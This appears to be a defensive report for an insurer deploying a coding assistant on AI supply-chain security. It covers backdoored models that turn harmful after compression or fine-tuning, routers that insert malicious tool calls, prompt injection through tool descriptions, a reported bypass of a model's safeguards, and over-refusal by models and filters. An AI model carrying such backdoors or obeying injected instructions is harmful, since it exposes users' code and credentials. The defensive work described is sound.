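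Rounding changes a model slightly, so an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user compresses it. Batzolis and colleagues include such models among the threats at this stage. Someone who tests the published file finds nothing wrong. The attacker has to predict how users will round the weights, which is easier because most people use a few popular programs with standard settings.

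This weakens the case for compressing the model in-house. If the software firm had prepared its weights this way, the insurer would activate the attack by converting the model itself.

The same idea could apply to fine-tuning. A publisher could prepare a base model whose harmful behaviour appears only after further training, provided it can guess roughly what that training will be. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning would again miss the behaviour.

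Compression can change a model's behaviour even when no one intends harm, because it slightly alters every weight. If the model's predictions on ordinary text change little on average, that suggests its quality has held up, but it may no longer refuse the few requests it should refuse.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

A company can also send its examples to a provider that trains and runs the tuned model. The provider then holds those examples, and the contract determines how long it keeps them and whether its staff may read them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common safeguards: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model, and moderating its use.

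Microsoft checks both the fine-tuning data and the trained model in its Azure service. If it detects harmful content above a set severity in the data, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* likewise says the company checks all fine-tuned models.

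Customers can find these checks hard to predict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported that a dataset and settings that had once passed the safety tests now failed. A reply said OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a harmless training file without saying what triggered the block. These two complaints don't show how often such errors happen. The checks can also miss damaging data, as when a classifier passed Wang and colleagues' entire dataset.

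The customer knows which examples it sent and can test the model's answers. As with any hosted model, it can't check the model's files. It also can't confirm how the provider trained the model. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether findings about adapters apply to it.

Some of these services are also closing. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Customers can use their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January. Anyone who still relies on such a model will need to find a replacement and test it.

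### A before-and-after test

The insurer can find out whether its changes weakened the model by giving the same test to each version:

1. Collect requests that the assistant should refuse, such as requests for malicious software, and a second set of harmless requests that merely sound risky.
2. Fix the opening instructions, chat template, tools and sampling settings, using the ones planned for production.
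3. Run both sets on the original model and on each modified version.
4. Record refusals, harmful answers and missing answers separately.
5. Compare the versions and read the answers that changed.

A small test will miss a moderate decline. Suppose the original model correctly refuses a proportion *p* of the first set and the modified model refuses *q*. The number of requests needed for each version is

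*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size.

| Fall in correct refusals | Requests per version |
| --- | --- |
| 95% to 80% | 76 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 95% to 93% | About 2,200 |

In a test with 435 requests, a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% means about 22 fewer refusals. With 50 requests, the same fall would mean only two or three fewer, which could easily be chance.

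The formula assumes that each version gets its own sample of requests. Giving both versions the same requests and comparing the answers pair by pair usually takes fewer requests. If the modified model stopped refusing 7% of the requests and started refusing another 2%, about 280 would be enough. The insurer should still plan for 435, because it can't know these percentages in advance. If it tests after each of its four modifications, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. It should therefore repeat a failed test with new requests.

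Counting refusals alone can give a misleading picture of a model's safety. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests on both refusal and safety. The two scores disagreed on about 11% of the answers, most of which were safe but contained no explicit refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with more requests as training went on, even though the share of harmful answers fell.

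A model that refuses most requests can still behave badly when it answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced threats and sexual insults after tuning on a general instruction dataset, though the original model had not. It also reports that harmfulness varied between models tuned in the same way on the same data. Because results from one training run may not apply to the next, the insurer has to test the model it will deploy.

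The harmless requests in the second set test for excessive refusals, which would soon lead programmers to abandon the assistant. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found that some achieved low rates of harmful answers by refusing many harmless requests.

The insurer should count missing answers separately because they can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reported comparatively good results for a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, but recorded answers to only 64% of the requests in one test and 82% in another. The study also found that rewording requests exposed further failures, so the insurer should test several phrasings of the most important requests.

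The last test must use the compressed model file and software that the insurer will use in production. Some programs compress a model as they load it, so the test must include that step if the insurer uses one of them. The insurer should compare the compressed model with the original model and with the merged model before compression. If only the compressed model fails, the insurer can try a different compression method or use more bits per weight. If rounding error alone caused the failure, it would probably shrink at 8 bits. If the failure persists or changes abruptly between methods, the insurer should suspect the source of the weights and go back to the developer's own release.

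## Securing the serving software, resellers and add-ons around a model

Even if the insurer's model passes every test, other programs can alter its answers or steal the data sent to it. When a programmer asks the coding assistant to repair a failing test, the agent on the programmer's machine collects the relevant files, adds the insurer's instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the gateway checks the customer's account, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's password and forwards the request. The host passes the request to an inference server, the program that loads the weights and produces answers. The model might reply with a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The reply returns through the gateway, the agent runs the command, and the result goes back to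 the model for the next step.

Encryption protects the request between machines, but the gateway and the host both have to decrypt it. What an intruder can do depends on where they are:

| Point | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Prompts, answers and any passwords in them | The choice of model, the instructions, the answers and the tool calls |
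| Host | Prompts, answers and the weights | Which copy of the model runs, and with what template and settings |
| Inference server | Requests from every customer who shares it | Answers, and often anything else on the same machine |
| Tool server | Whatever the agent sends to the tool | The results that the model reads next |
| Programmer's machine | Source code, passwords and keys | Any file or system that the programmer may change |

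A tool call runs with the programmer's permissions, so someone who controls the gateway can run commands on the programmer's machine without breaking into it.

### Flaws in inference servers

Large models often run as several processes that send each other data over a network. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported a flaw it called ShadowMQ in Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. These inference servers loaded Python pickle objects, which can contain an attacker's code, from anyone who could connect to a certain port.

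The products shared the flaw largely because their programmers had copied code. According to a comment in SGLang's file, the code came from vLLM, and Max Server used code from both. Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024, about a year before Oligo published the full list, but fixing one project does not fix the same code in others. When a company reads about a flaw in one inference server, it should check whether its own server contains the same code.

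Other flaws are in the features around the model. In August 2025 the security company Wiz showed that an attacker without an account could combine three flaws to take over Nvidia's Triton server, starting from an error message that revealed too much. In February 2026 OX Security reported that a specially made video could run code on vLLM servers that accept video links. The fault was in a video library that many other programs use. A coding assistant doesn't need video, so its host can avoid this kind of flaw by leaving video support off.

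Researchers found these flaws, and their reports are not evidence that criminals used them. An attacker has to reach the server first, which is often easy. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 internet addresses in 130 countries where outsiders could reach Ollama, a popular program for running models. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so somebody had usually changed that setting. Nearly half of the servers advertised support for tool calls. The count covers about ten months. Many servers appeared only briefly, and about 13% of all the servers accounted for three-quarters of the sightings.

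Anyone who finds such a server can use its computing power and may be able to read or delete its models. If the insurer hosts its own model, it should put the inference server on a private network, require a login and install security updates promptly.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that does not want a reseller to see its prompts can run its own gateway. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that typically holds keys for several model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

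The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Trivy had already been compromised, and LiteLLM's automated build system always fetched and ran the newest version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read passwords it did not need. The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so a review of the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

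Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as one step in a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already reached Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after the attack, the campaign reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such campaigns spread because malware in one package steals publishing keys from the developers who install it, and the attackers use those keys to alter more packages.

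The malware in LiteLLM collected cloud passwords, database passwords and access keys, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, which manages groups of machines, it tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the group.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company's engineers discovered the attack. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on much longer.

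LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, the packages would already have been in quarantine by then.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute would have produced about 258,000 downloads while those versions were available, so nearly half of all installations must have fetched the newest version automatically. The number of victims is probably much smaller than 119,000, since one company's automated builds can download a package many times. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were unaffected because the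 image specified exact versions of everything it contained.

### The Mastra compromise

On 17 June 2026 an attacker published new versions of more than 100 npm packages belonging to Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents. The count is 131 in CrowdStrike (2026), more than 140 in Microsoft (2026) and 141 in SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*.

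Mastra's own code stayed the same, but each new version required one extra package, easy-day-js, which imitated a popular date library called dayjs. The attacker had published a harmless version of easy-day-js, 1.11.21, the day before. The altered Mastra packages required that version or a later compatible one. By the time they appeared, the attacker had published version 1.11.22, which contained malware, and npm installed it automatically. The malware ran during installation, so it could infect a developer who installed Mastra but never used it.

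The malware searched browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and let the attackers send further commands. On some Windows machines, they then installed a second backdoor and a service that ran at startup with the highest privileges. Deleting the Mastra package would not remove any of this software. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that overlaps with the one CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima.

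The attacker used the npm account of a maintainer who could publish every Mastra package. According to Snyk, the account belonged to a former contributor who had never lost those rights. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* relays a different explanation from Mastra, that a current employee who had been approached through LinkedIn clicked a link during a call. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet often works this way. Mastra needed to close old accounts if Snyk is right, or to use phishing-resistant logins if its own explanation is right. In both versions, the attacker was able to publish more than 100 malicious packages from one stolen account because its owner had rights over the whole collection.

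Microsoft noticed the attack because the publishing pattern had changed. Mastra's automated system had published every earlier version of the main package, but somebody published the altered version by hand, using an anonymous email service. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) found that the attacker altered the packages over 88 minutes. Together the packages normally have more than 1.1 million downloads a week, or about 6,500 an hour, but none of these accounts gives the number of infected machines.

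### Resellers that serve something else

Running a gateway takes work, so many customers buy access from a reseller instead. Some resellers use fraudulent or stolen accounts, while others save money by answering with a cheaper model or a more compressed copy. They can also alter the answers. The customer receives only text and can rarely tell from a single answer which model produced it.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two sets of samples. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the reseller's endpoint (the address that accepts requests), then measures how much the answers differ. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. If *k* is a score for how similar two answers are, its square is

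MMD² = average *k*(trusted, trusted) + average *k*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × average *k*(trusted, endpoint)

If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester can mix all the answers, randomly split them into two sets many times, and recalculate the result for each split. If the difference is real, the original result should be larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones.

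A 2024 study found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. At the test's 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would be expected to differ by chance. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The host may have compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake, none of which is necessarily dishonest.

The evidence about resellers that hide their sources is more worrying. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with prompts designed to identify a model by its style. Eleven failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a test of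 medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's style supports the claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that a bad score may come from an unreliable service. They also excluded gateways that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter, so the 45.83% does not apply to those gateways. Their results are still a good reason to avoid anonymous resellers, particularly since four of the 17 have already closed.

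Some intermediaries attack their customers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites measurements by Liu and colleagues of 428 cheap routers, the gateways described above. Nine (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls into answers, and 18 (4.2%) misused credentials that passed through them. Two used methods to avoid detection, so the true numbers may be higher. Many resellers also rely on the same software. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied used open-source relay programs, mainly One API and its derivative New API, so a flaw in that code could affect customers of many resellers at once.

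### Catching partial substitution

A reseller is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that earlier tests, once adjusted to tolerate honest differences in settings, could not detect a reseller substituting the model on 10% of traffic when the tests used 200 requests. Its own method uses a trusted copy of the claimed model to measure how improbable each answer is, then counts the answers that score more than 3 standard deviations above what is typical for that model.

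Suppose a substitute model writes 20 of 200 answers, and its answers typically score 4 (an invented figure). The average over all 200 rises by only 0.4, which a different temperature setting could also cause. But most of the 20 score above 3, and the claimed model would normally produce far fewer scores that high. Calculating the scores requires a local copy of the claimed model, so the method suits open-weight models such as the insurer's.

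For closed models, the tester can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarm in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which a reseller used a different model for 15% of the traffic.

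*AgentProv* (2026) detects model substitution by giving a model several tools and recording which one it chooses. It detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models. It suits agents because tests based on written answers can wrongly accuse an honest provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) prompts the model for random text, since each model's output is biased in its own way. It also cites research in which a fine-tuned weaker model imitated the answers that such tests expect. A dishonest reseller could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model, so tests should resemble ordinary work.

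The insurer could run such a test every month at different times of day. A pass would apply only to that period and would be weak evidence against rare attacks. If a router altered one answer in 10,000, a test with 200 requests would have only a 2% chance of receiving an altered answer.

The Proxy Knows Too Much proposes running routers inside protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This could prevent the router's operator from reading or changing requests. The customer would still have to trust the provider that receives the requests from the router.

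### Tool servers and skills

A tool server is a program that gives an agent new abilities, such as searching a bug tracker or sending email. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when doing a particular kind of task. Developers share both through public registries.

Both add text to what the model reads. A tool server supplies a description of each tool, and a malicious description can contain instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn about the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate permissions. For example, a weather tool with no access to the insurer's code could return text that causes the agent to copy the code using another tool.

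In September 2025 the security company Koi described a malicious email tool server called postmark-mcp, which imitated a real company's product. Its first 15 versions were harmless, so even a careful review of them would have found nothing. The next version added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the server's developer. The package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week.

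Skills have had worse problems. In February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw personal agent, and judged 341 (12%) malicious. A single campaign had uploaded 335 of these, so the figure reflects how easily one group could fill an open registry. It does not measure how often users installed a malicious skill, and it may not apply to registries that review uploads.

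### Invented package names

Language models sometimes write code that requires nonexistent packages. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register a package under one of them and put malware in it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker could predict them. The tested models are at least two years old, and newer ones may invent fewer names.

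People do install packages whose names models invented. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded an empty package under "huggingface-cli", a name that models often invented, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found an invented package name in agent skills that people had copied into 237 code repositories, and he registered the name before an attacker could.

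These cases show that criminals have a real opportunity, though neither case involved one. When an agent installs packages without asking, a programmer has no chance to notice an unfamiliar name first. The insurer can let its agent install packages only from an approved list and have a person check each addition.

### Five controls in order of effect

The order below is a judgement about how much harm each control would have prevented:

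| Control | LiteLLM | Mastra | Malicious router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | The scanner could not have read the publishing passwords | The stolen account could have altered only a few packages | A planted command could have reached only what the assistant needs |
| Separated credentials | Victims would have lost fewer keys | Victims would have lost fewer keys | The router would have seen fewer passwords |
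| Pinned versions | Protected users of the official Docker image | Would have protected installations from an existing lock file | No effect |
| Limited outbound traffic | Stolen passwords could not have reached the attackers' address | Blocked the main malware in a test | Could stop a planted command from sending data elsewhere |
| Logging | Would show which machines installed the bad versions | Would show which machines contacted the attackers | Would record the planted command |

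Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions it needs. The insurer's assistant needs a copy of the code and a place to run tests, but it doesn't need to publish software or read customer records. It should also ask for approval before running risky commands, because router attacks work best when an agent runs everything without approval. Approval protects less against subtle attacks, since a router can use a language model to make its additions look like the real model's output.

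Separating credentials limits what one break-in can expose, so the assistant's machine should hold only one gateway key, with a spending limit. Short-lived credentials also help because a thief has little time to use them. After the attack, LiteLLM began moving to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, whose keys soon expire.

The insurer should pin the versions of its software packages, as it does for the model. A lock file pins every package, including those that other packages bring in, and records their hashes. Pinning only Mastra would not have been enough for someone who picked an altered version, because its dependency easy-day-js could still change. Pinning also doesn't help when the first version installed is already malicious, as with an invented package name.

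PyPI also recommends a cooldown, for example refusing any package less than three days old. The LiteLLM and Telnyx malware was in quarantine within four hours, so a three-day cooldown would have prevented both infections. But a cooldown delays security fixes too. For flaws with a public demonstration, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration. Security updates therefore need an exception, which some update tools already make.

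Limits on outbound traffic, which stopped JFrog's backdoored model from leaking secrets, can also work against malicious packages. Likhith installed an altered Mastra package behind such a limit, and the first stage of its malware could not download the rest. He works for StepSecurity, which sells the product he used, but the result makes sense because the attack depended on that download. Such a limit would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent hidden copies of emails through the same email service as the originals.

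Logging helps the insurer find out which machines to rebuild and which passwords to replace after an attack, though it doesn't prevent attacks by itself. The logs should be on a separate machine because malware can erase evidence from the one it infects. The first stage of the Mastra malware deleted itself after running, and the later backdoor erased the command history on Windows.

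## Keeping an inventory and preparing for withdrawal or compromise

Suppose the insurer's coding assistant passes every test, and months later somebody discovers one of its parts is harmful. The insurer must then find out which of its systems contain that part. The publisher probably can't warn the insurer directly, because people who publish weights rarely know who has copies.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

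In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then took them down because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and soon uploaded it again.

Taking down a model leaves its fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions in circulation. Their files have different hashes from the original's, so a search for the original's hash misses them, even if they keep the harmful behaviour.

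Warnings often fail to reach the people who run these versions. A hub shows its warning on the original model's page, but a program that downloads the model by name never displays that page. Formal warnings can also be slow. Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' security discussions cites research in which disclosure through vulnerability databases took up to 392 days. Developers sometimes report problems much sooner on a project's discussion pages, as they did when attackers hid cryptocurrency miners in Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. The insurer should follow those pages for every model it runs.

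### How far flagged models spread

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published a study of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January. They searched GitHub and Hugging Face's hosted applications for the models' names and used Hugging Face tags to trace fine-tuned derivatives.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
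| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently referenced model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, so many references are unrelated to a finished product. The next was a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which appeared in 449 projects and 82 hosted applications. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives had moved to the safer safetensors format. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24, so the lack of a warning on their pages was little evidence that they were safe.

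The researchers traced data flow through the Python files in their sample to see how programs load flagged models. Many programs put the model's name directly in the loading command. Others first passed it through a variable or a separate function, so the line that loads the model doesn't show which model it is. Anyone compiling an inventory from source code therefore has to trace the name through the program.

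In a narrower analysis of 289 models, the researchers found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to the reported flaw. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. Leaving it out is not always dangerous, because PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

The study probably overstates the number of dangerous systems, because scanners raise many false alarms and the researchers did not run the programs to check that they load the models. It may also have missed some dangerous systems, because the researchers could not see private projects or model names that a program assembles while running, and the scans do not look for poisoned training data. The evidence that people keep using models after a public warning is much stronger than the evidence that those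 models harm them.

### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials lets a company search for a component without reading all its code. For the coding assistant, it could contain these entries:

| Entry | What the insurer records | What it could find out in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | The developer's 27-billion-parameter model, with its exact version and hash | Whether a warning about the base applies |
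| Data | The software firm's training code and the insurer's own | Whether a poisoned dataset went into the weights |
| Adapters and merged models | Each one's publisher, version and hash | Whether a harmful part is inside the finished file |
| Later changes | Who tuned, merged and compressed the model, and with what software | Which steps to repeat |
| Finished files | Hashes of the compressed weights, template and tokenizer | Which servers run this version |
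| Licences | The terms for every part | Whether it may keep using and changing the model |
| Host | The insurer's own servers, or the hosting company | Whom to contact and who received the prompts |

Two open standards can hold most of this information. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024. A company can produce a valid file in either format and still leave the training data blank.

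Official guidance is firmer about keeping an inventory than about its format. Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, tells companies to list their AI assets and the connections between them, and to be able to restore a known good state. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding hashes and licences to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials.

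European law gives buyers some help. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but it exempts many freely licensed open-weight models unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require makers of digital products to keep a bill of materials from December 2027. The bill only has to cover the product's direct components, so it may omit the parent of a model that a supplier bought.

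Records are incomplete wherever a supplier doesn't know a model's origin or won't disclose it. On Hugging Face, publishers decide whether to name a model's parent, and only 22.2% of the flagged models had one listed. Some of the others probably had no parent, but a missing tag could also mean that the publisher left it out.

Nguyen and colleagues propose combining bills of materials with machine-readable warnings that pass from a model to its derivatives. Ordinary software has a similar system, VEX, for reporting whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The proposal would work only if publishers named the models theirs were derived from.

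### Inferring a model's ancestry

If the software firm won't name its base model, the insurer can compare the firm's weights with those of likely candidates. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. Swapping two of a neural network's processing units, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so the order of the units doesn't matter. Two models trained from different random starting values have unrelated units in the same positions, while a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's arrangement.

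The test measures how similar the two models are position by position, then randomly shuffles one model's units and measures again. If *k* of *T* shuffles produce at least as much similarity as the original order, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles produces an equally good match, *p* is 0.001. Unrelated models that meet the test's assumptions have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a result that low. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. An auditor who compares one model with 100 possible parents still needs a strict threshold, because a 5% threshold would produce about five false matches if none were related.

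A publisher could hide a model's ancestry by shuffling its units before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that matches units by their activity. It is robust to shuffling and can identify which parts of a model came from another, but it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate.

Customers of a gateway can't see a model's weights, so they have to compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the insurer's model.

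Ancestry tests can identify the base model for the inventory, but they don't identify the training data or show that a model is safe. A student model trained from scratch on another model's answers would appear independent in the weight test, although it may have acquired some of the teacher's behavior.

### Responding to a poisoned adapter

Suppose that on 1 June the publisher of the insurer's adapter announces that an intruder replaced it in April with a poisoned copy. The insurer merged that copy into its assistant on 20 April. It could respond in this order:

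1. Find the affected systems. Staff search the bills of materials for the adapter's hash. Searching the servers would miss it, because merging and compression left no separate adapter file. The records show that the production assistant and two test copies contain it.
2. Stop them. Staff first cut off the assistant's tools and network access, then save the model file and logs as evidence before shutting it down. They also pause any automated job that might reinstall the same version.
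3. Rotate credentials. From a clean machine, staff cancel and replace every password and key that the assistant could have read since 20 April. They do this after stopping it, so that it can't read the new ones. They also check whether anyone else used the old ones.
4. Return to a known version. The insurer restores the last version built without the adapter, checks its hash and repeats the safety tests. If it kept only the latest file, it has to rebuild the assistant from the original parts.
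5. Review what the model wrote. Staff look for harmful code in every change the assistant made since 20 April, starting with those that affect logins, network connections, software packages or the build system.
6. Notify the people affected. The insurer tells the hub and the adapter's publisher what it found, and warns anyone who received the assistant's code. Legal deadlines can be short. New York's financial regulator, for example, gives insurers 72 hours to report certain cybersecurity incidents.

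The review could take longest. If the assistant made 40 changes each working day, the insurer would have about 1,200 to check, which would take 400 hours at 20 minutes each. Suppose the insurer fully reviews the 200 riskiest changes and finds no problems in a random sample of 150 from the other 1,000. By the rule used earlier for clean tests, up to about 2% of the 1,000, or 20 changes, could still be harmful. A sample can help the insurer decide how urgently to review the remaining changes, but it can't replace that review.

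If the insurer trained another model on the assistant's answers, it should withdraw that model too and test it before using it again, because distillation can pass on hidden traits. Staff can rehearse the first step by picking an adapter at random and timing how long it takes to list every system that contains it.

### Losing access to a model

A sudden loss of access can also create a security problem, because programmers who need to finish their work may switch to an unchecked model or an anonymous reseller. They may get little warning, as when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order on 12 June, effective immediately, to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had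 no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter cited national security without giving details. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

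Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who had already tested one could switch to it. Buying Fable through a cloud company would not have helped, because those companies got the model back later than Anthropic's direct customers. The restored service had a new filter that blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A company returning to Fable therefore had to test its product again.

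A second American supplier might have faced similar limits. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), Stanford FSI describes foreign concern that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI models. Stanford FSI expects countries to seek guaranteed access to foreign models while also developing their own or adapting open-weight ones.

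Commercial disputes can also cut off access to models. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership, and that OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, and said it would not supply future models. Cursor's customers, who had no part in the dispute, stood to lose OpenAI's models in the tool.

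The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that also gives the tool, now called Grok Build, access to OpenAI's Astra models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs. Customers who had prepared an alternative did not need it, but they couldn't have known that in August.

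If Chinese open-weight releases stopped, the loss would be slower, because the insurer could keep running its copy while newer models gradually overtook it. Developers are already moving towards model sizes that China's draft export rules would control. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold of 2 trillion. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the releases now but is making clear that it can.

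### Concentration and the cost of a second supplier

Many products that appear independent depend on the same few base models. In the study of flagged models, four bases accounted for 206 of the 419 derivatives. If the insurer's main and backup models share a base, a backdoor in that base could affect both. Using two hosts for the same model protects the insurer from a server failure but not from a fault in the weights.

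Most of these models also reach users through one hub, Hugging Face. The site had more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies when Nvidia announced in September that it was buying the company, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Nvidia already dominates the market for AI chips. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. These questions are not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

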